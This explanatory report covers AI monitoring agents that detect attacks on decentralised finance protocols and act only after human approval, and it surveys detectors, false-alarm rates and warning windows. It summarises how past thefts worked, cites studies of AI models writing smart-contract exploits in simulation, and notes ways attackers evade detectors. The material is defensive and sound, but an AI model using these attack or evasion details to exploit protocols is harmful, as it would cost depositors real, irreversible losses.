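# AI agents that monitor blockchains for attacks on decentralised finance and act only with human approval

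## What is an on-chain monitoring agent?

An on-chain monitoring agent is software that watches a financial service running on a public blockchain, investigates activity that looks like an attack, and asks people to approve a response. "On-chain" means recorded or executed on a public blockchain. The work resembles that of a bank's fraud desk, except that anyone, including attackers, can read the transactions, and there is no bank to reverse a payment after it has gone through.

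### Blockchains and decentralised finance

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which follow common rules to agree on new entries. Once they accept an entry, nobody can in practice alter it.

A transaction is one signed instruction to the ledger, such as "send this money to that account" or "run this program with these inputs". If a transaction fails partway, the network undoes all its changes, but the sender still pays the fee. The network adds transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for financial programs, a new block arrives about every 12 seconds.

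A smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and executes. Anyone can call its public functions by sending a transaction, and it can hold money and pay it out automatically. Developers usually publish the source code so that users can check it, but flaws are hard to repair after deployment. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that deployed contracts are immutable by design, and that their owners may be pseudonymous and offer no channel for reporting a flaw. Some developers work around the immutability with a proxy, a fixed contract that forwards every call to a second contract, which the developers can replace.

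A decentralised finance (DeFi) protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer one financial service, such as lending or currency exchange. In a typical lending protocol, depositors put money in to earn interest, and borrowers put up collateral worth more than they borrow. The contracts get the value of the collateral from a price oracle, the protocol's source of asset prices. No person checks the price before a loan is made, so if the oracle reports a price that is too high, the contracts lend too much.

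A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender keeps its money. Traders use flash loans to profit from price differences between exchanges, but an attacker with almost no capital can also use one to borrow millions of dollars.

Governance is the process for deciding changes to a protocol, often by a vote among token holders. Many protocols add a timelock, an enforced delay between the approval of a governance or administrative action and its execution. The delay gives users time to read the change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. Other powers belong to a multisig, an account whose transactions need signatures from a set number of keyholders, such as any two of the five in a 2-of-5 multisig.

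Protocols often give a multisig the power to pause them, using a privileged call that suspends some or all of their functions. An emergency pause normally skips the timelock, since a delay of days would defeat its purpose. A pause stops honest users as well as thieves, which is the main reason to want a person's judgement before anyone triggers it.

### The six-step loop

The monitoring agents in this report work in a loop. The language model does only the middle part of the work, though people often call the whole system an "agent".

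1. Observe. Ordinary software, following fixed rules, reads every new block. It also reads the mempool (the public queue of transactions that no block yet includes), oracle prices and pending governance actions.
2. Score. A fast program, the detector, scores every transaction and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. It can combine fixed rules, such as "flag any withdrawal above $1 million from an account less than a week old", with a statistical model that its developers have trained on past transactions.
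3. Investigate. The investigating agent, a language model with tools, gathers evidence on the alert and reaches a verdict.
4. Recommend. The language model proposes an action and sets out its grounds. Fixed rules limit which actions it may propose, and on what evidence.
5. Obtain approval. People decide. An approval gate, which is a technical barrier and not merely a policy, stops the proposed action until authorised people approve it.
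6. Act and record. Fixed code sends the approved transaction and stores the evidence, the verdict, the approvals and the outcome.

Ordinary software can do much of the observing without artificial intelligence. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts and sells monitoring, publishes a minimum list of things to watch: every use of a privileged function, oracle prices that move beyond a set threshold, flash loans that touch critical contracts, changes to the timelock's queue, and changes to the people who can sign for a multisig. Software can read a new signer from the ledger, but deciding whether that signer is a routine replacement or an intruder takes context, and a language model may help with that decision.

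A monitoring agent uses much the same tools as a human analyst. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests drawn from 541 past attacks, let agents fetch a contract's source code, translate raw machine code into a readable form, and look up stored values as they stood at a chosen block. For some tasks, agents could also read an execution trace, the full record of the calls and state changes that a transaction makes. The most useful tool for a defender is probably simulation, running a transaction on a copy of the blockchain's state to see its effects without sending it. Because the copy includes the real balances and every connected contract, a simulated theft succeeds or fails much as a real one would.

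Such work is too expensive to do for every transaction. Locating the flaw in a single contract cost an average of $1.30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in those tests, and a busy blockchain carries a million or more transactions a day. So the detector screens every transaction at low cost, and only the alerts go on to the language model. Passing a case to a slower and more capable reviewer is called escalation, and the last reviewer is a human.

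*DeXposure-Claw* (2026) describes a system that tracks risk across DeFi protocols and hands its findings to a human supervisor as tickets. It uses totals for each protocol rather than individual transactions, and it does not trade or intervene. Before it can issue either of its two most serious kinds of recommendation, it must pass two checks, one on the health of the incoming data and one on the system's confidence. If either check fails, the supervisor gets a "safe-mode" notice instead. These checks are fixed rules around a language model, and they limit what it can recommend before anyone reads the ticket.

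### How it differs from trading agents and audit tools

Trading agents read much of the same data as monitoring agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes agents that could call smart contracts directly to move money between lending protocols, manage collateral and track the risk of forced sales. It groups them with agents that trace wallets and follow governance votes. For oversight, the difference in powers matters more than the shared data. A trading agent controls money and acts on its own judgement to earn a return, while the monitoring agent described here controls no money and can at most request an action.

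Audit tools look for flaws in code, usually before launch. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether agents can find, fix or exploit 117 serious flaws from 40 past audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting flaws, against 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that detection results were unstable, both in the original benchmark and in its own evaluation.

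Even a perfect audit covers only the code. In May 2026 an attacker obtained a key belonging to StablR, a company that issues digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reported that StablR let any one of three keys approve new tokens. The attacker became administrator, removed the legitimate operators, created about $13.5 million in unbacked tokens and took roughly $3 million. The contracts worked as their owners had configured them, but a monitor can flag a sudden change of administrators because it happens on-chain.

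### One suspicious withdrawal

Millbrook is an invented lending protocol used as the example throughout this report. It holds $50 million and reads its prices from an oracle. Governance changes wait in a two-day timelock. A 2-of-5 multisig can pause the protocol.

One afternoon, a day-old account deposits a million units of a thinly traded token. The oracle's price for the token has risen from $1 to $6 in the past hour, so Millbrook values the deposit at $6 million. The protocol lends up to 75% of the value of collateral, and the account borrows the full $4.5 million in dollar-backed tokens and withdraws it.

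The observing software reads the withdrawal in the new block and recent oracle prices. One of the detector's fixed rules is triggered because the account is new and the sum is large. The statistical model also gives a high score because a sixfold price rise immediately followed by a maximum-size loan is rare in Millbrook's history. The detector then sends an alert to the investigating agent.

The agent retrieves the execution trace and compares the oracle's price with prices on other exchanges, where the token still trades at about $1.10. At that price the collateral is worth $1.1 million against a debt of $4.5 million, which leaves Millbrook $3.4 million short. The agent then simulates a second loan of the same kind on a copy of the current state. The simulated loan succeeds, so the money still in the protocol is also at risk.

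The agent recommends pausing new borrowing and leaving repayments open. All five keyholders receive a request with the price comparison, the simulation result and the exact call the multisig would make. After two of them check the evidence and sign, fixed code sends the pause, and the system stores the whole file for later review.

The pause does not recover the first $4.5 million, but it protects the remaining funds until a lasting repair takes effect. That repair, such as refusing that token as collateral, has to go through governance and wait out the two-day delay.

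Suppose instead that every exchange had shown a price of $6 because a large company had just announced that it would accept the token. The withdrawal would then be an ordinary loan to someone whose tokens had risen in value. The account would be just as new, the sum just as large and the detector's alert the same, but a pause would shut out Millbrook's customers for no reason.

### Why the calls for continuous monitoring have grown

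One reason is that AI agents have become good at attacking contracts. In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020 and had ten AI models attack copies of them in simulation. Because a model might remember a published attack, the researchers separately counted the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together produced working exploits for 19 of those, or 56%, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to the typical case.

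The same researchers then ran two of the models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two previously unknown flaws. The exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation, slightly more than the $3,476 it cost to run GPT-5 on the whole set, or $1.22 per contract. The researchers could not reach a developer for one of the two contracts, and four days after the agent found its flaw, a real attacker found it too and took about $1,000.

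The margin has probably widened since. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported an updated version of the test, with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after every tested model's training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release, exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, for $35 million in simulated theft. The simulated takings of successive Anthropic models had been doubling about every 0.7 months since late 2025. The sample is small, and someone had already exploited each of these contracts, so the result can't be used to estimate how many apparently sound contracts a model could exploit. It does suggest that models can now exploit flaws that a skilled human attacker could.

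Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but repairing a contract is harder than attacking it. In the CyberChainBench tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote patches that blocked the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% of cases had a patch that also let every legitimate transaction through. These cases came only from the 153 of 541 contracts that used a proxy, since the others could not be patched. For those others, the only remedy may be to pause the contract, if the developers built in that option, or to rescue the funds, and both depend on someone noticing the attack in time.

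Security figures began to say publicly that attackers had the advantage. In May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder and former chief technology officer of OpenZeppelin, wrote that he considered all of DeFi unsafe and was advising friends and family to leave it. The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026) quoted his reasoning: "Defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit". Thieves had taken nearly $630 million from DeFi protocols in April. Aráoz had left OpenZeppelin in 2019, and Gizmodo reported that the company distanced itself from his comments.

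Others in the industry disagreed with Aráoz. Marc Zeller, founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, a group tied to the large lending protocol Aave, replied that less than 10% of DeFi's problems in the past year had come from code. The founders of Aave and the exchange Uniswap argued that defenders benefit from the same AI tools. Aráoz answered that his point applied to operational security and protocol design as well as code.

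Zeller's figure weakens the claim that AI bug-hunting explains the recent losses, and direct evidence of AI-assisted theft is still thin. Huang, Ji and colleagues cite one prominent case, the 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer. The attack cost over $120 million, and the security firm Halborn saw signs that the attacker had used a language model. Zeller's figure also strengthens the case for monitoring, because audits do not cover stolen keys and deceived staff. In CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?*, Deddy Lavid, chief executive of the security firm Cyvers, said one-off audits are not enough and called for continuous monitoring, live simulation and automated systems that can slow or pause activity. OpenZeppelin, which like Cyvers has a commercial interest in the conclusion, makes a similar argument from past losses.

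Still, the largest thefts of early 2026 show the limits of audits. The attackers who took $285 million from the trading protocol Drift spent six months deceiving the people around it, until members of its security council unknowingly signed transactions that handed over administrative control.

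## What can the agent see before money is lost?

In the Millbrook example, the alert came after the first $4.5 million had gone. Whether a monitor can alert earlier depends mostly on where it looks. Some attacks appear in a governance queue days ahead, some appear in the mempool seconds ahead, and some become visible only when a block includes them.

### Pending transactions

While a transaction waits in the mempool for a block producer to pick it up, anyone can see who sent it, which contract it calls and with what inputs. A monitor can simulate the transaction, and if the protocol ends up with far less money than it started with, that is a fairly direct warning of an attack.

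On Ethereum, an attack transaction with a good fee can enter the next block, within about 12 seconds of being sent. The defender has less time than that, because the transaction that pauses the protocol must get into a block ahead of the attack, usually by offering a higher fee.

Attackers can bypass the mempool by sending a private transaction directly to block producers. Watching the mempool gives no warning of such an attack, because the public first sees the transaction when it is final or nearly so. *LookAhead* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) found private transactions in 80 of 142 attacks on Ethereum protocols (56.3%). The share rose from 44.4% in the first half of 2022 to 77.8% in the second half of 2023.

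A private transaction is not suspicious in itself, because traders use private channels to avoid sandwich attacks, in which a bot spots a pending purchase, buys first to push the price up, and sells straight afterwards. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 31.8% in November 2024 to 50.1% in February 2025. The shift has gone further for token swaps, whose public share fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026, according to *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026).

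Some networks have no public mempool to watch. Base and Arbitrum, which run on top of Ethereum, send every transaction to a single operator that decides their order. Solana forwards transactions to the next few block producers.

Block producers still see a private transaction before it is final. Gai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Blockchain Large Language Models* that a detector could screen private transactions if block producers ran it. Private transactions also leak. Some private channels show pending trades to outside trading firms, and Heimbach and colleagues identified 2,875 private transactions that probably became public when the network discarded the blocks carrying them. A protocol like Millbrook can't rely on block producers to run a detector or on leaks to reveal an attack.

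### Newly deployed contracts

The LookAhead system gets around private transactions by looking for the attacker's contract. Many attacks take a long series of steps that must all succeed together, so the attacker writes them into a contract, deploys it, and triggers it with a second transaction. Once a block includes the deployment, the contract's machine code is public, even if the attacker sent both transactions privately.

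A defender has to respond between the transaction that creates the attacker's contract and the one that steals the money. That gap was at least 100 seconds in over 60% of the attacks that Ren and colleagues studied. In July 2023, Conic Finance lost more than $3 million to a private transaction that came 36 seconds after the attacker's contract appeared. The contract contained its target's address in plain form, and the target had an emergency shutdown function, so a fast enough warning could have prevented the theft.

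LookAhead translates the machine code into a short summary of the contract's functions and the outside contracts they call. One statistical model scores the summary, a second scores a list of traits, and a third combines the two scores. Several of the traits separate attackers from ordinary developers quite well:

- More than 70% of attack contracts had funding from anonymous sources, against about 10% of harmless ones.
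- Only 1.6% had published source code, against more than 85%.
- More than 60% contained a function for receiving a flash loan, against less than 1%.

In a test on the newest fifth of the data, LookAhead detected 86.7% of attack contracts and flagged 0.16% of harmless ones. Analysis took about 11 seconds on average, fast enough to finish before the attack in 92.8% of cases.

Ren and colleagues also ran the system live on Ethereum for about 23 days. It examined 23,463 new contracts and flagged 129, of which 26 went on to carry out attacks, causing losses of over $150,000. About 20% of its alerts were therefore right, compared with 93% in the test. Attack contracts are much rarer on the live network than in the test data, and many bots that trade on price differences look like attackers. Still, five or six alerts a day for the whole of Ethereum are few enough for an agent to investigate. Working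 out whom to warn is harder, since only 53.9% of the attack contracts in the study's data revealed their target in advance.

The live run caught all four relevant attacks that security companies reported in that period, but four cases are too few to estimate reliably how many it missed. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) retested LookAhead on 455 attack contracts and 20,000 harmless ones, and LookAhead missed 35.2% of the attacks. Against simulated attackers who disguised their contracts as ones with published source code, it missed 59.6%.

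FinDet has a language model read a plain-language description of each contract's machine code, at a cost of about $0.003 per contract. It missed 7.7% of the attacks and flagged 4.8% of the harmless contracts. It would raise nearly 50 false alarms a day at the rate of deployment in the LookAhead trial, which was roughly a thousand contracts a day. Raising FinDet's alarm threshold reduces the false alarms but causes it to miss more attacks.

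Neither system helps when an attacker deploys a contract and carries out the attack in the same transaction. The attacker can put the whole theft in the contract's constructor, which is code that runs once, during deployment. The money is then gone by the time anyone can inspect the contract on the blockchain. Of the 506 attacks that Ren and colleagues first collected, 37 (7.3%) worked this way and another 29 (5.7%) used no contract. The study excluded both groups, so its detection rates don't count them as misses.

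An attacker who deploys a contract and uses it in separate transactions within the same block leaves a defender almost as little time as one who does both in a single transaction. This happened twice in the live trial. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) treats this as a basic flaw in contract inspection. Defenders have time between deployment and attack only because attackers have chosen to leave it, and attackers have more reason to remove that delay as more protocols watch for new contracts.

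### Confirmed blocks

Once a block includes a transaction, a monitor can read its execution trace, even if the sender used a private channel. A typical warning sign is a large outflow after a sequence of calls that has never occurred on the protocol before. The alert comes too late to stop that transaction, so it can only help protect funds the attacker has not yet taken.

In March 2022 an attacker took about $2 million from the Revest protocol in four private transactions over about 17 minutes. Gai and colleagues later ran their detector, BlockGPT, on the protocol's history, and it ranked the first of the four as the most abnormal transaction in that history. Pausing the protocol after that transaction could have stopped the other three. When an attacker takes everything in one transaction, an alert is useful only for tracing the money and warning protocols that run similar code.

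### Oracle prices

For prices, a monitor compares each value from the oracle with a reference, such as the median price on several large exchanges. A simple rule raises an alert when

|oracle price − reference price| / reference price > threshold

When the Millbrook borrower took the loan, the oracle's price was $6 and the price elsewhere was about $1.10, a deviation of |6 − 1.10| / 1.10 = 4.45, or 445%. With a threshold of 10%, the alert would have come when the oracle passed $1.21. The oracle's price took about an hour to reach $6, so the keyholders might have had most of that hour to stop loans against the token. Under this rule, a price that is twice the reference deviates by 100%, but one that is half the reference deviates by only 50%, so a protocol may want a lower threshold for prices that are too low.

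A real crash can trigger the same alert. Suppose a token falls from $100 to $80 on every exchange within a minute while the oracle still reports $100. The deviation is 25%, though there has been no attack. Oracles lag by design. Chainlink, a widely used oracle network, updates a price when it has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. *Pricing of wrapped Bitcoin and Ethereum on-chain options* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison of two oracles with a three-exchange median around the collapse of the exchange FTX. According to the paper, one oracle drifted further from the median on volatile days, and Chainlink's 2.5% update threshold could delay its prices.

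An alert threshold below the oracle's update threshold would produce constant false alarms. The right alert threshold differs from feed to feed. *Signals and Spoils* (2026), a study of the forced sales of collateral on 10 October 2025, found large differences between networks in both of Chainlink's update settings.

An alert during a crash still has some value, because an outdated price is dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it. One of the attacks in the LookAhead trial took $21,500 by exploiting an outdated price. Stopping new loans until the oracle catches up may be sensible, but stopping repayments would hurt borrowers who are trying to save their collateral.

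The rule also depends on the reference market. In a thin market, where few people trade, a modest order can move the price a long way. If someone sells enough there to push a $1 token down to $0.70, a correct oracle price appears 43% too high, and the monitor may recommend a needless pause. The monitor can also miss a real attack, which is worse. If the oracle and the monitor both take their prices from the market that the attacker has moved, the two prices match and the deviation stays near zero.

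*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a price feed's resistance to manipulation depends on how much liquidity the market has and how much it costs to move the price. That cost can be small compared with the reward. *From Means to Medians* (2025) recounts the Mango Markets case, in which a trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token, borrowed against it and withdrew over $116 million. A median across several deep markets is safer because distorting one of them does not move it far. But even a perfect reference price gives the agent no advance warning if an attacker uses a flash loan to move a price and exploit it within a single transaction.

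### Governance proposals and timelock queues

Governance can give far more notice, depending on where in the process the delay comes. Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a token meant to hold a steady value, let its depositors vote on changes. According to Halborn, an emergency function let a two-thirds majority skip the standard process and carry out a proposal 24 hours after it was submitted.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a governance proposal to the Beanstalk protocol and waited the required 24 hours. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the community had no code to review because the proposal pointed to an address where no contract yet existed. On 17 April the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in a flash loan and used it to gain a voting majority. The same transaction deployed the missing contract, passed the proposal, transferred the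 protocol's funds and repaid the loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of governance attacks, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The developers, Beanstalk Farms, paused the protocol afterwards.

The attacker did not use a private channel, and Gai and colleagues found that the transaction was publicly visible for about 30 seconds before a block included it. In their later test, BlockGPT ranked it as the most abnormal transaction in the contract's history. BlockGPT takes 0.16 seconds on average to rank a transaction, so detection would have left nearly all of the 30 seconds, but the investigation, the approvals and the pause would all have had to fit into that time. By comparison, the Ronin bridge was paused within 40 minutes of the first suspicious activity in August 2024, which OpenZeppelin counts as a success.

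If the attacker had put the same proposal to a vote at Millbrook, borrowed votes might still have won, but the proposal would then have sat in the timelock for two days, compared with those 30 seconds. Depositors could have withdrawn their money, and anyone with the power to cancel the proposal could have done so. Beanstalk's 24-hour wait came before the vote, when the proposal looked like a harmless filing with no support, whereas a timelock starts after the vote, when everyone knows the change will happen unless someone stops it.

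Many protocols lack the protection of a delay before an approved proposal is executed. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 organisations that run protocols through token-holder votes. Of the 24 that vote on-chain, nine had no delay, and the others waited between one and three days.

Delaying a governance proposal helps only if people can tell what it will do. An agent can easily check whether the address the proposal points to contains any code yet, and whether anyone can read that code. This check should rarely raise an alert. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) found that of about 120,000 addresses that proposals pointed to, only 1,172 had no published source code, and 140 came from the Beanstalk proposal's technique of fixing a contract's address before its code exists.

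Another check compares a proposal's description with what its code does. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate the proposal from vote to execution and list every action it takes. A language model must then find the passage in the description that justifies each action, and any action without one raises an alert. This worked much better than asking the model whether the description and the code matched overall. The system found 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alerts were correct. Among more than 10,000 past proposals, it found 69 that looked clearly malicious, though the projects had confirmed only nine. The simulation can't run without the proposal's code, so a proposal like Beanstalk's would have to go straight to a person.

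A proposal can be described honestly and still be dangerous because of who is voting for it. In July 2024 a group of accounts pushed a disputed proposal through at the lending protocol Compound. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. A monitor that tracked only votes would have had about half an hour's warning, but one that tracked token purchases could have had months, because 29 linked addresses had been buying tokens over the previous four months. Observers on Compound's forum were suspicious, but they estimated the attackers' holdings at about 325,000 tokens when the true figure was over 680,000.

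Someone must also have the power to act on the warning. Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to force a proposal through. Five failed, and in each a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. The other five succeeded, including one at Yuan Finance, where such a party existed but did not cancel the proposal.

### Use of administrative keys

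Administrators can often change a protocol without a vote, for example by replacing its code or adding a new signer. A monitor reads these changes from confirmed blocks, or from the timelock queue if the protocol delays them. The warning sign is usually a change that the team had not planned. For code replacements, OpenZeppelin recommends comparing the new machine code with the last version that auditors approved, which is an exact check that needs no language model.

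How much warning the agent gets depends on whether a protocol's delays apply to administrators as well as users. The UPCX protocol made users wait before withdrawing and held governance proposals for seven days, but its administrators faced no such delay. Wango and colleagues describe how an attacker took over one administrative wallet in April 2025, replaced the withdrawal code with a version that skipped the wait, and moved 18.4 million tokens in one transaction, a loss of about $70 million. In a case like this, the agent's only warning is the time between the attacker changing the code and taking the money.

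### Transfers across bridges

A bridge moves value between blockchains by locking tokens on the first and releasing or creating the same amount on the second. A monitor reads both chains to check that each release has a matching deposit. *Safeguarding Blockchain Ecosystem* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 65.7% of the attack transactions in its data had no counterpart on the other chain.

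When a bridge releases tokens without a matching deposit, that is a strong warning, but a deposit without a release may just be a transfer still on its way. Matching records don't rule out theft, because some attackers trick the bridge into recording a deposit that never happened. In February 2022 the Meter.io bridge lost an estimated $4.2 million this way. That theft was visible in the execution trace, which lacked the step that should have moved the tokens. If an attacker controls the service that carries messages between the chains, the transactions on each chain can look normal, and a monitor that relies on falsified data will miss the theft.

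By the time a monitor finds a release with no matching deposit, the bridge has normally paid out. Some bridges, however, leave time for a challenge first. In August 2022 an attacker submitted a fraudulent block to the Rainbow Bridge, and according to OpenZeppelin an automated watchdog challenged it within 31 seconds. The bridge rolled the block back and no user lost money, but no human approved the challenge.

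### Notice and human response

The table assumes that the people who must approve a response are on call.

| Signal | Typical notice | Could a human act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Public pending transaction | Seconds; about 30 for Beanstalk | Very unlikely |
| Private pending transaction | None | No |
| New attack contract | Often over 100 seconds; none if it attacks during deployment | Sometimes, if the target is clear |
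| Suspicious transaction in a confirmed block | None for that transaction; sometimes minutes before the next | Only to protect the remaining funds |
| Oracle price deviation | From none, with a flash loan, to about an hour in the Millbrook example | Sometimes |
| Late surge of votes | About half an hour at Compound | Possibly, if someone can veto |
| Proposal in a timelock | One to three days | Yes, if the code is readable and someone can cancel it |
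| Administrative change with a timelock | The length of the delay | Yes, if someone can cancel it |
| Administrative change without a timelock | None, or the gap before the theft | Rarely |
| Unmatched release from a bridge | None, unless the bridge delays payment | Only with a delay, or to protect the remaining funds |

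## How are suspicious transactions found, and how many alarms are false?

A monitor can check an oracle price against prices on other exchanges, or a bridge withdrawal against its deposit. When an attack targets a protocol's code, there is usually no second record to check against. The attack is a valid transaction that calls public functions in an order, or with values, that the developers did not expect, and the detector has to distinguish it from thousands of harmless ones.

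Detectors use pattern rules or anomaly detection to find suspicious transactions. Pattern rules describe the shape of known attacks, so they will miss a new kind. Anomaly detectors learn what normal use of a protocol looks like and flag departures from it. They may catch a new kind of attack, but they will also flag a user who does something harmless for the first time.

### Pattern rules

*DEFIRANGER* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sets out rules for one kind of attack, price manipulation. Typically, the attacker makes a large trade in a pool of two tokens to move the price there, profits from a protocol that relies on that price, and then reverses the trade to recover the original money.

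The raw execution trace of such an attack is hard to read. One transaction in the 2020 theft of about $24 million from Harvest, an investment protocol, contained 1,316 calls between contracts. DeFiRanger deletes every branch of the trace in which no tokens move, which removed 94% of the calls in that case. It then combines the remaining transfers into financial actions. For example, it counts one token going into a pool and a different token coming out as a trade. Finally, it looks for a trade, a gain from another protocol and a reverse trade, all by the same account within one transaction.

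DeFiRanger flagged 524 of 350.8 million Ethereum transactions, and researchers confirmed by hand that 432 of these (82%) were successful attacks. The 432 came from only nine incidents, five of them previously unknown. Its rules were much less accurate for attacks that distort a price another protocol relies on, the type that threatens lending protocols. Of 101 alerts of that type, 41 were successful attacks and 51 were arbitrage, in which a trader profits from price differences between exchanges. The rules can mistake arbitrage for an attack because both involve buying a token and selling it back within one transaction.

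DeFiRanger would not have detected the Millbrook theft, because its rules only match a sequence within a single transaction and the token's price rose over an hour before the loan.

Writing each rule by hand also takes time, and imitators can be quick. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GenDetect*, found that over 69% of the DeFi attacks they studied strongly resembled an earlier one, and that some copies followed within hours or days. Their system takes one confirmed attack and turns it into a rule automatically:

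1. It sorts the functions in the attack into categories such as "swap" and "borrow". It does this from the source code, because names can mislead: "deposit" moves money, while "beforeDeposit" may only run a check.
2. It keeps the calls that the attacker made and drops those that the protocol made in response.
3. It separates steps that involve widely held tokens, such as ether, from steps that involve a project's own token. Attacks tend to involve both, while harmless transactions often involve only one.
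4. It measures how much of the known attack appears in each new transaction.

The measure in the last step is

similarity = 1 − (steps of the known attack that are missing from the new transaction / all steps of the known attack)

Suppose the known attack has 10 steps, and a new transaction contains eight of them along with 30 irrelevant ones. The two missing steps give a similarity of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. GenDetect calculates a score for each group of tokens, takes a weighted average, and flags the transaction if the result is at least about 0.7. Adding steps or changing their order does not lower the score, so a copycat gains little from either. The original attacker can still interfere with detection by padding the first attack with irrelevant steps, which then become part of the rule.

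In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless trades, GenDetect missed 3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless trades. When the attacks came from a different source than the training data, it found only 73% to 77% of them.

Cai and colleagues also ran GenDetect on about 3 million real exchange transactions. Of its 2,679 alerts, 682 were from publicly known incidents and 56 were previously undisclosed attacks, which had caused over $1.5 million in losses. Another 79 were false alarms, and 1,862 were trades by bots that profit from price gaps or from the order of transactions. The researchers' definition of false alarms excludes the bot trades, and without those trades 90% of the alerts were correct. If a defender could not filter them out, the figure would be 28%. The reported false-positive rate of 3% is easy to misread, because it matches the false alarms as a share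 of all alerts, not as a share of harmless transactions.

### Learning what is normal

BlockGPT, the detector that ranked the Beanstalk and Revest attacks as the most abnormal transactions in their contracts' histories, has no rules about attacks. Gai and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on the execution traces of 68 million transactions. The model learned to predict each element of a trace, such as an address, a function or an amount, from the elements before it. The score for a whole trace is the sum of these predictions:

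log p(trace) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the elements of the trace, and each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the element that came next. A trace with many elements that the model rated as unlikely gets a very low score. BlockGPT ranks a contract's transactions by this score and flags the lowest-scoring share, whose size the operator chooses.

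It placed 49 of 124 attacks among the three most abnormal transactions for their contracts. Catching more attacks means many more false alarms. For contracts with at least 10,000 transactions, flagging the most abnormal 0.1% of transactions caught 7 of 29 attacks, with an average of 120 false alarms per contract. Flagging 1% caught 18 attacks, with about 820 false alarms per contract, and flagging 10% caught 21, with about 7,300.

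A low score also shows a reviewer only that a transaction is unusual, not which part of it is dangerous.

### How HOUSTON works

*HOUSTON* (Meng, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) describes an anomaly detector that gives a reason with each alert. It builds two models of each protocol, one of the order in which people call its functions and one of the values those functions handle. Each model is roughly a list of everything that has happened so far, not a neural network. The detector raises an alert when a transaction departs from either list.

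The interaction model reduces each transaction to a short sequence of calls, its fingerprint. It keeps only calls from outside the protocol that change the protocol's stored data or cause tokens to move. It ignores people sending the protocol's tokens directly to each other, which happens constantly and rarely matters. At Millbrook, a customer who deposits collateral and takes a loan would leave the fingerprint [deposit, borrow]. HOUSTON raises an alert if a fingerprint has never occurred before.

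Finding suspicious transactions mostly involves deciding which calls to leave out. When Meng and colleagues let the model use every call, its false alarms rose from 6,568 to 1,258,841.

The second model uses likely invariants. An invariant is a property of a program that always holds, and a likely invariant is one that has held every time so far. HOUSTON looks for four kinds:

- a number that is never zero;
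- an address or similar identifier that always has the same value, or one of a known set of values;
- a number that is always equal to, at least as large as, or no larger than another number;
- two addresses or similar values that are always identical.

For example, HOUSTON might learn that every collateral deposit at Millbrook has used one of 12 tokens. A deposit of a counterfeit token would break that invariant, but so would the first deposit of a token that Millbrook had just approved.

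Comparing every pair of variables would produce many meaningless invariants, such as "the time is always smaller than the reserve", so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1, select the pairs worth comparing. This cut the invariant model's false alarms by 27.2% without losing any detections, and cost about $100 for the whole dataset. Violations of a new invariant can't raise an alert until after a short waiting period, which is based on the number of transactions that support the invariant and the age of the contract.

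HOUSTON updates both models after every transaction. If a harmless transaction causes an alert, HOUSTON adds its fingerprint to the list so that the same sequence does not raise another alert. This reduces false alarms over time, but if reviewers wrongly dismiss an attack, HOUSTON also comes to treat that attack as normal.

### The Euler attack

Both models flagged the 2023 theft of about $200 million from Euler, a lending protocol. A logic error in Euler's function for donating money to its reserves let the attacker distort the relationship between loans and collateral.

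The transaction that attacked Euler made 150 calls, which HOUSTON reduced to eight. In those eight, a donation came before a liquidation (the forced sale of a borrower's collateral). That sequence had never occurred at Euler before, and the attack could not have worked without it.

The invariant model flagged the liquidation itself. In every earlier liquidation, a stored value recording the status of a safety check had been nonzero. This time it was zero because the attacker had skipped a step that legitimate users normally take. The attack could have succeeded with that step included, so a more careful attacker could have avoided this alert but not the one from the interaction model.

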